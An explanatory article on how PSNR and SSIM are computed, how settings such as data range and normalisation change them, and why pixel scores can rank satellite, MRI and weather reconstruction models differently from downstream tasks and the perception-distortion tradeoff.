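# Why PSNR and SSIM can rank generative image models differently from the applications that use the images

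## What is being compared when an image reconstruction model is scored?

Image reconstruction recovers a detailed image from data that are too coarse or incomplete to determine every detail. Hospitals use it to shorten MRI scans, remote-sensing researchers use it to sharpen satellite pictures, and meteorologists use it to turn coarse maps of the atmosphere into local ones. Neural networks now do much of this work, after learning the conversion from pairs of poor and good images.

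Developers usually show that a new network beats older ones by reporting two scores, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and SSIM (structural similarity index). Both measure how closely a reconstruction agrees with a reference image, a high-quality image of the same scene that the developer treats as the truth. The people who use the images tend to have other questions, such as whether the roads on the map exist, whether a lesion is visible, or how likely a flood is. Several research groups have ranked the same models both by pixel scores and by how well their images answer questions of this kind, and the two rankings do not always agree.

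### Three reconstruction problems

Earth-observation instruments that capture finer detail generally photograph a given place less often. MODIS covers the whole globe every day, but each of its pixels is 500 metres across. Landsat-8 has 30-metre pixels and returns to a given place only every 16 days. Sentinel-2 provides 10-metre pixels about every five days, while NAIP, an aerial survey of the United States, provides 0.6-metre pixels once every one to three years. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoSR-Bench, a benchmark for super-resolution, the task of producing a finer image from a coarser one. Models must go from MODIS to Landsat-8 resolution or from Sentinel-2 to NAIP resolution. Both tasks require enlarging the image about 16.7 times in each direction, so each input pixel becomes roughly 280 output pixels. The model's output is compared with a real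 image of the same place, taken by the finer instrument at nearly the same time.

An MRI scanner records the body's response to changing magnetic fields. Each recorded number gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a pattern of broad or fine stripes that contributes to the image. The space of all these frequencies is called k-space, and the inverse Fourier transform turns a complete k-space into an image. Filling k-space is slow, and Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) noted in *fastMRI* that an examination can easily exceed 30 minutes. An undersampled scan saves time by skipping part of k-space, but the inverse Fourier transform alone then produces aliasing, false patterns laid over the anatomy. The reconstruction model has to produce the image that the full scan would have given. To test it, researchers take a complete scan, keep its image as the reference, delete some of the k-space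 data and give the model the rest.

Meteorologists call their version of the task downscaling. Global weather data often come on grids with cells about 25 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to capture the effects of local terrain. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes CorrDiff, a model that turns a 36-by-36 grid around Taiwan into a 448-by-448 grid with 2-kilometre cells. The output covers temperature, wind and radar reflectivity, a quantity that tracks rainfall, but the input contains no radar data. The reference comes from a numerical weather simulator that Taiwan's weather agency adjusts with radar measurements, so it is not an observation in the ordinary sense.

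### Why one measurement fits many images

In each case, the input does not fully determine the image. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) generated sharp, clearly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture. Li and colleagues give a satellite example of dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 metres wide, smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel. The light from the tree blends with the light from its surroundings, so it may be impossible to work out where in the pixel the tree stood. The uncertainty in MRI is more clearly defined. According to *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026), if noise is negligible, the recorded k-space values are fixed and only the skipped ones can legitimately differ between candidate images.

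Better inputs do not solve this problem, because the large-scale state of the atmosphere does not determine exactly where rain falls. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) tests rainfall models in unusually favourable conditions, with coarse inputs made by blurring the same simulation that supplied the fine-scale reference. Even so, the best models that output a single map reach an average spatial correlation of only about 0.83 with the reference.

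The posterior distribution is the range of true images compatible with the measurement, each with its probability. For example, suppose that one coarse pixel covers two fine ones, that its brightness of 50 is their average, and that places of this kind always have a bright roof (100) in one fine pixel and dark ground (0) in the other. The two possible true images have the roof on the left or the right. If both are equally common, each has a posterior probability of one half.

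The posterior mean is the average of all the candidates, here 50 and 50. It has the lowest expected MSE (mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels) of any single answer, but it is a uniform grey patch, which is not one of the candidates. A posterior sample is one candidate drawn at random according to its probability. It shows a sharp roof, but on the wrong side half the time. Similarly, in full-sized images, the posterior mean is sharp where the measurement determines the detail and blurred elsewhere, while a sample is sharp everywhere but partly wrong. Nobody can write down the true posterior distribution for images of knees or storms, so models approximate it, or some feature of it, from training data.

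### Regression models and generative models

Developers train a regression model to output one image with the smallest average pixel error. During training, a program compares each output with the reference image pixel by pixel and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. If the program squares the differences, the ideal output is the posterior mean, as Menon and colleagues derive. A better network design does not change that ideal. If the program uses absolute differences, as is also common, the ideal is the median of the candidate values at each pixel. Like the mean, this median usually smooths the image. Legasa and colleagues report that models with a single output smooth rainfall maps and under-represent extremes. Training penalties designed for rainfall partly correct this, but the model still returns one map per input.

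A generative model is instead trained to produce images that look drawn from the real distribution. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a discriminator network learns to classify images as real or generated, while a generator network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) introduced SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges photographs four times in each direction. Its training also penalized departures from the reference, measured on features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels. SRGAN always gives the same sharp image for the same input, with no indication of how many other images would have fitted that input.

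Training a diffusion model involves gradually adding random noise to real images until it obscures them, and teaching a network to reverse this one step at a time. To reconstruct an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the coarse or incomplete measurement. Different starting noise gives a different image. If training has gone well, each image is approximately a posterior sample, and a set of them, which forecasters call an ensemble, shows the spread of possible images.

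The two families overlap in practice. CorrDiff uses a regression network to predict the mean, then a diffusion model to add the missing fine structure. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) also starts from the posterior mean, then moves it towards a realistic image, aiming to keep the MSE as low as a realistic image allows. Users can also average an ensemble of samples, which brings back much of the smoothness. When Mardani and colleagues averaged 32 CorrDiff samples, the mean absolute error for radar reflectivity was 2.54, almost the same as the 2.51 of the regression network alone. A pixel score for a generative model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed on a single sample or an average of many.

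### Four kinds of criterion

Most papers score image reconstruction models on pixel agreement. MSE, PSNR and SSIM all compare a reconstruction with its reference location by location. PSNR expresses the MSE in decibels, and SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small patches. A thin road drawn slightly too far to the left therefore counts as an error twice, once where the road should be and once where the model put it.

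Physical fidelity concerns measurable properties of the real system, such as the amount of variation at each spatial scale, the total rainfall or the strongest gust. Mardani and colleagues found that their regression network's maps lacked variation, especially in radar reflectivity, and that the diffusion step largely restored it. These checks usually ignore location. The maps generated by *MERRA-Flow* (2026), a downscaling system for NASA's GEOS-FP weather data, have realistic variation nearly down to the grid scale. Yet when the average of those maps was compared with the reference, its RMSE (the square root of the MSE) was 27% lower than the coarse input's for temperature, but only 8% lower for wind speed and 0.5% lower for precipitation.

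Distributional accuracy can be tested loosely or strictly. The loose test compares the statistics of a large batch of outputs with those of a large batch of real images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does this with features from an image-recognition network. The strict test checks the probabilities in each individual case. If an ensemble gives heavy rain one chance in ten, heavy rain should follow about one time in ten. Legasa and colleagues stress that a model can pass the loose test and fail the strict one, by generating storms that the day's conditions rule out or by missing storms that those conditions allow. CorrDiff's ensembles, for instance, were too narrow for most variables, and the reference values frequently fell outside the predicted range.

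Downstream performance is how well a task is done using the image. In *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021), a regression model beat the diffusion model SR3 on PSNR and SSIM, but an object-recognition program was significantly more accurate on SR3's images. A downstream result is closer to what users care about, but it is specific to one task and to the program or person performing it.

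*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics for medical images into three tiers: pixels, then features and distributions, then clinical use. It has no separate tier for physical fidelity, which would be an awkward omission for weather maps.

### Rank reversal

A rank reversal occurs when model A beats model B on one metric but loses to it on another, using the same data. GeoSR-Bench contains a clear case. Li and colleagues enlarged Sentinel-2 images of southern Texas with nine models, adapted a mapping network called SegFormer to each model's output, and scored the resulting road maps against known roads using F1. F1 combines the share of real road pixels that the network found with the share of the pixels it marked as road that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

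| Model | PSNR in dB (higher is better) | Road-mapping F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ATD, a regression model | **17.89** | 0.56 |
| UPSR, a diffusion model | 17.44 | **0.61** |

The two other mapping networks in the study also did better on UPSR's images, so the result is probably not specific to SegFormer. However, there is no reversal on buildings in southern Wisconsin, where ATD has both the higher PSNR (19.07 against UPSR's 18.15) and the higher F1 (0.42 against 0.34). A reversal applies only to a particular pair of models, pair of metrics and dataset, so it does not establish that either model is better in general.

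A low correlation between two metrics is weaker evidence that they rank models differently. The correlation can be low but positive even when both metrics put the models in the same order, for instance if the gaps between models are uneven. Only a negative correlation guarantees that at least one pair has swapped places. A high correlation doesn't rule out a swap either. Li and colleagues found that PSNR generally agreed better with task performance when the weakest models were included. One model scored 8.47 dB on river images where the others scored between 28 and 33, and an outlier like that can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Among the best three models for a task, the ones a developer would choose between, the correlation was often weak or negative.

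Some studies show only that a metric misses one kind of error. In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) damaged an MRI image in five ways, including changing the brightness, adding noise and cutting a hole out of the anatomy. All five versions had the same PSNR, and SSIM did not reveal the hole. This is a serious defect in a medical metric, but the example doesn't compare models, so it doesn't show whether either metric would pick the wrong one.

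### Visual preference

Human preference is another criterion, and it can also reverse the rankings given by pixel agreement. When Ledig and colleagues collected opinion scores from human raters, SRGAN won by a large margin, although their regression network had set new records on PSNR and SSIM.

An image can look good and still show the ground inaccurately. In GeoSR-Bench, a diffusion model called BiDiff produced detailed pictures with small trees, but the trees did not line up well with the real ones. Researchers call plausible detail that is absent from the real object a hallucination. Li and colleagues had three networks estimate vegetation height from BiDiff's pictures. Compared with using the unsharpened Sentinel-2 input, two of the networks made errors more than 50% larger, and the third did slightly better.

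The distinction is easy to miss in medicine because the same specialist may supply both kinds of evidence. A radiologist who rates how realistic a scan looks is giving an opinion, and Zhou and colleagues caution that such expert reviews remain subjective. The same radiologist performs a downstream task when marking lesions, if someone else checks the marks against a confirmed diagnosis.

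## How are PSNR and SSIM computed?

PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel errors. SSIM also depends on the brightness and contrast of the image around each error, so the same error can lower the score a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. Both scores change with settings that many papers don't report.

### MSE and PSNR

Call the reference image *x* and the reconstruction *y*, and number their pixels from 1 to *N*. The MSE is then:

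$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

PSNR compares this error with the data range *L*, the gap between the smallest and largest values a pixel can take:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

An 8-bit image stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so *L* is 255. If every pixel is wrong by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. If every pixel is wrong by 1, the PSNR is 48.1 dB. Two identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

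Because PSNR is logarithmic, halving the MSE adds about 3 dB and cutting it to a tenth adds 10 dB. In the road-mapping comparison from GeoSR-Bench, the regression model ATD scored 0.45 dB higher than the diffusion model UPSR, so its MSE was about 10% lower. ATD's score of 17.89 dB corresponds to an RMSE of about 13% of the data range, so even the higher-scoring model's pixel values differed substantially from the reference.

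On a single image, PSNR always ranks models in the same order as MSE, provided that *L* stays the same. Over several images, the order can change depending on whether the researcher averages before or after converting to decibels. For example, suppose model A has an MSE of 10 on one 8-bit image and 1,000 on another, while model B has an MSE of 200 on both. The average of the two PSNRs is 28.1 dB for A and 25.1 dB for B, so A ranks higher. If the researcher averages the MSEs first, the PSNR is 21.1 dB for A and still 25.1 dB for B, so B ranks higher.

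Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one pixel that is wrong by 100 adds as much to the MSE as a hundred pixels that are wrong by 10. The position of an error has no effect. Wang and Bovik, two of the designers of SSIM, point out that the squared error at each pixel is independent of all the others. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would turn them into static but leave the MSE and PSNR unchanged.

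### The three parts of SSIM

In *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), Wang, Bovik and colleagues designed SSIM to predict how people would rate an image's quality. They assumed that human vision is adapted to pick out a scene's structure, which does not depend on the lighting. SSIM therefore separates changes in brightness and contrast from changes in pattern.

The calculation starts with a small window at the same place in both images. In that window, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average pixel values, and the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is positive if the two images tend to get brighter and darker in the same places. SSIM combines these into a luminance term *l*, a contrast term *c* and a structure term *s*:

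$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}, \quad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}, \quad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Each term equals 1 when the two windows match in that respect. Apart from the constant, *s* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it can be negative if one pattern is the inverse of the other. The score for the window is the product of the three terms. With the usual choice of $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure terms merge into one fraction:

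$$\text{SSIM} = l \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

A fraction becomes unstable if its denominator is close to zero, and adding $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevents this. An earlier version of the index without them was unreliable in nearly flat areas. Wang and colleagues set $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, which gives 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images. They described 0.01 and 0.03 as "somewhat arbitrary", but found that changing them made little difference in their experiments.

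The original SSIM window is 11 by 11 pixels, with weights that follow a bell curve, so pixels near the centre count most. The program moves the window across the image one pixel at a time and calculates a score at each position. Papers normally report the plain average of these scores as the image's SSIM.

### Three kinds of damage with the same PSNR

Take an 8-bit patch with a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, and damage it in three ways. Halving the contrast moves every pixel halfway towards the mean, so the MSE is a quarter of the variance, or 100. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 100 also gives an MSE of 100, as does making every pixel brighter by 10. The PSNR is 28.1 dB in all three cases, but the SSIM differs:

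| Damage | Luminance term | Contrast term | Structure term | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Noise added | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Brightness raised by 10 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |

Some algebra shows why. The MSE within a window is the sum of two parts, the squared difference between the two means and the variance of the remaining error, $\sigma_e^2$. SSIM contains the same two parts, each divided by something that depends on the images:

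$$\text{SSIM} = \left(1-\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\right)$$

The error is 100 in all three cases, but the divisor is 559 for the halved contrast, 959 for the noise and about 22,100 for the brightness change. The divisor is larger for noise than for halved contrast because noise adds variance to the reconstruction, whereas halving the contrast removes some.

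The divisor in the luminance term is large here because the patch was already fairly bright. This roughly follows Weber's law, the finding that people notice relative changes in brightness more than absolute ones. The same change lowers the luminance term much more on a black patch, where raising the mean from 0 to 10 gives a value of only 0.06.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by damaging a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 for a change in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. They also took a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30 and had a program make its SSIM as high or as low as possible without changing its MSE or PSNR. The image that scored 0.93 kept the local structure of the original, while the one that scored −0.54 had its light and dark areas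 reversed in places.

SSIM also predicted people's ratings of compressed photographs more accurately than PSNR on every measure the researchers tried. They compressed 29 colour photographs to different degrees, making 344 images, and between 13 and 25 people rated each one. This is good evidence that SSIM suits compressed photographs, but the test included no medical scans or maps, and the viewers rated only how good each picture looked.

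### Flat regions

The constants have little effect on a patch with a variance of 400, but they dominate where the image is nearly uniform. For example, a window of the reference may have a faint texture with a variance of 5, while the reconstruction has an unrelated texture with the same variance and mean. The covariance is zero, so SSIM would be zero without the constants. With them, it is 58.5 divided by 68.5, or about 0.85. Two unrelated textures with equal means and a variance of 400 score only about 0.07.

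A reconstruction with no texture would score even higher, at 0.92, which is one reason why SSIM can favour blur. This matters where faint variations carry information. For example, a subtle difference between two soft tissues may have a small variance compared with a data range set by the brightest pixels in the scan. SSIM is then close to 1 in that area whether or not the reconstruction has the pattern right.

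### The assumed data range

The standard value of *L* for 8-bit photographs is 255, but scans and scientific data have no agreed value. *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2025) lists several common choices, including the range of values in one image, in the pair of images or in the whole dataset. Some researchers might also use the largest number the file format can store, even if the data never come near it.

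Since PSNR squares *L*, a value ten times larger multiplies the fraction by 100 and adds 20 dB. The same reconstruction would then score 48.1 dB instead of 28.1 dB. Every model in a table gains the same 20 dB, so their order does not change, but readers can't compare their scores with those in a paper that used the smaller range.

Making *L* ten times larger makes SSIM's constants 100 times larger. The three damaged patches above then score 0.984, 0.985 and 0.996, and the two unrelated faint textures score 0.998. Dohmen and colleagues note that SSIM is not very informative in such cases because the constants outweigh the image data.

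A different *L* can also swap the order of two reconstructions on SSIM. Compare the patch with halved contrast to a patch with somewhat stronger noise, of variance 170:

| Assumed data range | SSIM, contrast halved | SSIM, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0.821 | **0.835** |
| 510 | **0.864** | 0.859 |

The margins are small, but many published models also differ by small margins. It is also easy to double the range by mistake. According to Dohmen and colleagues, the SSIM function in the Python library scikit-image sets *L* to 2 by default for decimal-valued images, on the assumption that they run from −1 to 1. Many researchers scale their images from 0 to 1, for which *L* should be 1. Another library, torchmetrics, calculates *L* from the two images being compared.

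### Normalisation

The brightness of an MRI scan has no fixed unit. The same tissue can have different values on different scanners, or after a software update, so researchers usually rescale the images before comparing them. Min-max normalisation rescales an image so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Z-score normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

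Rescaling each image separately can create new errors. For example, a reference image might have 10,000 pixels, of which one is 0, one is 100 and the rest are 50. The reconstruction is perfect except that the brightest pixel is 200 instead of 100. With a data range of 100, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 40 dB. After min-max normalisation, the pixels that were 50 in both images become 0.5 in the reference and 0.25 in the reconstruction, so nearly every pixel is wrong and the PSNR falls to 12 dB. The brightest pixel, which was the only wrong one, now matches because it is the maximum of both images.

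Dohmen and colleagues measured how normalisation affects SSIM on real brain scans that they had deliberately damaged. Ghosting, which leaves shifted copies of the anatomy in the image, often raises the highest pixel value. Without normalisation, the SSIM of ghosted images was 1.03 times the median for all the damaged images, but after min-max normalisation it was 0.39 times the median. Trimming the most extreme values before rescaling makes min-max normalisation less sensitive to a few bright pixels. Z-score normalisation makes some pixel values negative, which SSIM's luminance term does not allow for.

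Researchers can also correct brightness differences or leave out part of the image. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* describes a test in which researchers rescaled every image to run from 0 to 1, then adjusted the distribution of brightness in each synthetic scan to match the real one, and scored only the pixels inside the body. Each step is defensible, and the researchers reported all of them. But the brightness correction requires the real MRI scan, which a clinic using the synthetic scan as a substitute would not have.

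Leaving out the background lowers the scores, because an empty background is easy to reproduce. If half of an image is black in both versions, including that half halves the MSE and adds 3 dB to the PSNR. It also raises an SSIM of 0.80 to about 0.90, because every matching black window scores 1.

### Windows and software

Two programs can return different SSIM scores for the same images and the same data range. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared widely used implementations and called the result a "bendable ruler". The video program FFmpeg, for instance, uses an 8-by-8 window that weights all pixels equally and moves four pixels at a time. The video-quality library LIBVMAF uses the 11-by-11 bell-curve window but shrinks large images first. Programs also differ at the borders, where part of the window falls outside the image. Some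 skip those positions, while others fill the missing area with zeros or a mirror image.

Shrinking matters most for super-resolution. Before calculating the score, LIBVMAF shrinks an image whose shorter side is 1,024 pixels by a factor of four in each direction, which removes much of the fine detail that the model was supposed to add.

Skipping the borders matters mainly for small images. An 11-by-11 window cannot be centred on the outer five pixels along each edge, which excludes 29% of the positions in a 64-by-64 image.

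Even a well-known library may not compute the 2004 version of SSIM by default. The default window in scikit-image is 7 pixels wide, according to *Image Thresholding* (2026). *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on SSIM for simulation data, explains that to reproduce the 2004 version, the user must turn on bell-curve weights and change how the program estimates variance. Breger and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which implementation and settings they used. They computed their own scores with the default functions in MATLAB R2023a, after dividing each image by its maximum value.

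### Blur and other damage in MRI scans

To find out which kinds of damage the scores pick up, Dohmen and colleagues took brain scans of 100 patients with tumours and damaged each one in 11 ways, at five strengths. Six researchers helped to adjust the strengths so that each level looked about equally severe for every kind of damage. The team also trained a network to outline the tumours. They measured how well its outlines on the damaged scans overlapped with those on the originals, using the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the median results for five kinds of damage, with SSIM and PSNR calculated without normalisation:

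| Damage | SSIM | PSNR in dB | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 38.27 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 31.54 | 0.86 |
| Tissue replaced by a mirror image of the other side | 0.95 | 30.80 | 0.71 |
| Whole image shifted sideways and vertically | 0.72 | 21.24 | 0.29 |
| Brightness shifted by a constant | 0.29 | 17.69 | 1.00 |

Dohmen and colleagues conclude that PSNR and SSIM underestimate blur, and so score blurred images higher than images with other kinds of damage. In the boat photograph, SSIM was lower for blur than for scattered dots, but all the boat images had the same MSE, whereas the brain scans had damage of similar visible severity. A blurred brain scan that looked about as bad as a noisy one had roughly a tenth of the noisy scan's MSE. SSIM can therefore penalise blur more than PSNR does and still penalise it less than a human viewer would.

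The brightness result is even more surprising, since SSIM was 0.99 for the brightened boat. The likely cause is the black background that fills much of each brain scan, where any brightening makes the luminance term drop sharply, as it did for the black patch. After any of the five normalisation methods, the brightened scans scored as identical to the originals. Similarly, the Dice score was 1.00 because the outlining network normalised its input, which removed the brightness shift.

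The replaced tissue is the most worrying case because mirroring one side of the brain onto the other typically adds a second tumour or removes the real one. Yet SSIM was 0.95, only slightly below its value for blur. Both scores are averages over the whole image, so a small but important change has little effect on them, and a missing lesion may barely change PSNR either.

These are all brain scans from a single type of MRI, and the damage was artificial. The exact scores would probably differ for other parts of the body, especially in images with less background.

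### Equal scores and misleading scores

The same averaging helps explain why Breger and colleagues got the same PSNR after damaging an MRI slice in five different ways, one of which was a hole. PSNR uses only the total squared error, so a large error in a small hole can lower PSNR exactly as much as a small error across the whole image.

SSIM can also miss a hole because it averages over all window positions. In a 256-by-256 image, a 20-by-20 hole touches about 900 of the 65,536 positions. Even if SSIM were zero in all of them, the average would fall only from 1 to about 0.986. LPIPS, a newer metric that compares features from an image-recognition network, did not detect the hole either.

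The researchers also found cases in which the wrong reconstruction scored higher even though no one had deliberately damaged the images. One involved CT scans for lung cancer screening. Doctors would like to reduce the X-ray dose in these scans, but a lower dose gives noisier data. Breger and colleagues simulated scans with less than 10% of a normal clinical dose and compared five reconstruction methods, four of which used machine learning.

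ItNet, the method behind the winning entry in an earlier CT reconstruction contest, had the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. But its image was too smooth, and the tumour was much harder to see than in the reference. It also blurred and lengthened soft tissue in the lungs, and in some places turned noise into structures that did not exist. FBPConvNet was second worst on all three metrics, but the researchers judged that it preserved the shape of the tumour best, although its image had more visible noise.

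They saw a similar pattern in brain MRI scans that two networks, XPDNet and E2E-VarNet, reconstructed from incomplete k-space data. Some of the images with higher PSNR and SSIM had more blur and more ringing, which is false ripples beside sharp edges.

The researchers selected these individual images to illustrate failures, so the images don't show how often the scores mislead. They also judged the CT methods by visual inspection. To show that FBPConvNet was better for screening, they would have needed to test how many tumours readers found with each method.

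## Why do blurred reconstructions get the best pixel scores?

In Breger and colleagues' lung CT comparison, the method with the best scores gave an image that was too smooth. This is expected because the posterior mean, the average of all the images compatible with the measurement, has the lowest expected MSE but is blurred wherever the measurement does not determine the details. A sharper reconstruction has a higher expected MSE, but matching the distribution of real images perfectly never requires more than double the lowest expected MSE.

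### Why the average has the lowest expected error

Call the true image *X*, the measurement *Y*, the posterior mean $X^*$ and the model's output $\hat{X}$. The model's error splits into two steps, from the truth to the posterior mean and from there to the output:

$$X-\hat{X} = (X-X^*) + (X^*-\hat{X})$$

Now square both sides and average over all the cases that might occur, which the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for. This produces the two squared steps and a cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[(X-X^*)\cdot(X^*-\hat{X})]$. For any given measurement, $X-X^*$ averages to zero by the definition of the posterior mean. The model receives only the measurement, so any further randomness in its output has no connection with the truth. The cross term is therefore zero, which leaves:

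$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\hat{X}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X^*\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert X^*-\hat{X}\rVert^2$$

The double bars stand for the sum of squared pixel values, so dividing by the number of pixels gives the MSE. The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model outputs the posterior mean. Changing that output in any way, even to make the image sharper, increases the expected error.

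In the roof example, two fine pixels are either (100, 0) or (0, 100) with equal chance. The grey answer (50, 50) is wrong by 50 in both pixels whichever image is true, so its MSE is always 2,500. A posterior sample is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 in both pixels the other half, when its MSE is 10,000, so its average MSE is 5,000, twice that of the grey answer. A half-sharpened answer of (75, 25) has an average MSE of 3,125, which is the unavoidable 2,500 plus 625 for being 25 away from the posterior mean in each pixel.

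### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Using a different score does not remove the problem. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves a general result about judging a reconstruction model by its distortion and by its perceptual quality.

Distortion is the expected dissimilarity between the true image $X$ and the output $\hat{X}$, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$. The measure $\Delta$ can be any function that is never negative and is zero for identical images, such as squared error or 1 minus SSIM.

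Perceptual quality is measured by a distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the model's outputs. The distance is zero when the two distributions match, and it does not depend on whether each output resembles its own reference. It corresponds to the loose test of distributional accuracy.

The name "perceptual quality" comes from experiments in which people guess whether an image is real or generated. If the two are equally common, the best possible guesser is right with probability

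$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the roof example, a uniform grey patch never occurs in reality, so the guesser is always right. Against posterior samples, the guesser can do no better than a coin toss.

Blau and Michaeli then asked how realistic a model's images can be if its distortion must not exceed a limit *D*:

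$$P(D) = \min_{\text{distortion}\,\le\,D}\; d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})$$

They proved that *P(D)* never rises as *D* increases, because relaxing the limit only adds models to choose from. The curve is also convex for most common choices of *d*. If a coin toss for each image decides which of two models to use, the combination has the average of the two distortions, and for these choices of *d* its distance from the real distribution is at most the average of the two distances.

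The curve is convex, so it is steepest at the low-distortion end. A model that already has nearly the lowest possible error must give up a lot of realism for a small further gain in PSNR, while a very realistic model must accept a large increase in error to become slightly more realistic.

The proof makes no assumptions about the distortion measure, so it covers SSIM and newer metrics that compare neural network features. However, a curve that never rises could be flat, and then the least distorted images would also be perfectly realistic. Blau and Michaeli showed that this can happen in special cases, but that no measure reliably achieves it. If the measurement leaves the true image uncertain and one model is uniquely best on the chosen measure, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images and measurements can make that model's outputs stop matching the real distribution. If several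 models tie for best, at least one fails to match it.

With SSIM, this can happen without blur. Suppose the roof is on the left 90% of the time, and SSIM is calculated over a window containing only the two pixels. The posterior mean, (90, 10), has the lowest expected MSE, but the highest expected SSIM belongs to almost exactly (100, 0), which scores 0.80 on average against 0.78 for the posterior mean. A model tuned for SSIM would therefore draw a sharp roof on the left every time, and would miss the 10% of cases where the roof is on the right. When the odds are even, the best answer for SSIM is the grey patch again.

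Choosing the single most probable image fails in the same way. Blau and Michaeli consider a number that can be −1, 0 or 1, measured with random noise of variance 1. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the most probable value given the measurement is never 0, although 0 is the true value one time in five. They also added noise to pictures made of 100 small tiles, most of them handwritten digits and about one in 11 blank. The posterior mean blurred the digits. Choosing the most probable tile kept them sharp, but more of the output was blank as the noise increased. When they trained GANs on the same task with increasing weight on realism, the outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

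### Why perfect realism costs at most 3 dB

A posterior sample has perfect perceptual quality because, for every measurement, it comes from the same distribution as the truth. Its MSE is the truth's expected squared distance from the posterior mean, which is the minimum MSE, plus the sample's own expected squared distance from that mean. These two terms are equal because the sample and the truth have the same distribution, so the total is exactly twice the minimum MSE.

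Under Blau and Michaeli's bound, a model never needs more than twice the minimum MSE to produce images that match the real distribution, which means a PSNR loss of at most about 3 dB.

The 3 dB gap holds when PSNR is computed from the average MSE. When PSNR is computed for each image and then averaged, the gap can be larger or smaller. In the original roof example, half the posterior samples are perfect and have an infinite PSNR, so the samples' average PSNR is infinite and the grey patch's is lower.

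The gap can also be much larger than 3 dB. Suppose that half the true images are nearly plain, with an MSE of 1 from the posterior mean, and the other half have a strong random texture, with an MSE of 1,000 from it. The measurement does not reveal which kind is present. In 8-bit images, the results are:

| Output | Average MSE | PSNR of the average MSE | Average of per-image PSNRs |
|---|---|---|---|
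| Posterior mean | 500.5 | 21.1 dB | 33.1 dB |
| Posterior sample | 1,001 | 18.1 dB | 24.1 dB |

Here, using a posterior sample instead of the posterior mean doubles the MSE, as expected, but lowers the average per-image PSNR by 9 dB. The posterior mean gets a very high PSNR on every plain image, whereas a posterior sample does so only when the sample is also plain. A generative model that is more than 3 dB behind in a published table is therefore not necessarily bad, because the gap depends on whether the researchers averaged the MSE or the per-image PSNR.

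### Wasserstein distance and the exact cost

The bound is only an upper limit. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) derives exactly how much squared error must increase to reach a given level of realism, as measured by Wasserstein-2 distance.

The Wasserstein-2 distance between two equally large collections of images is the square root of the lowest average squared distance between partners, over all the ways to pair each image in one collection with a different image in the other. For two normal distributions of single numbers, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it is $\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$.

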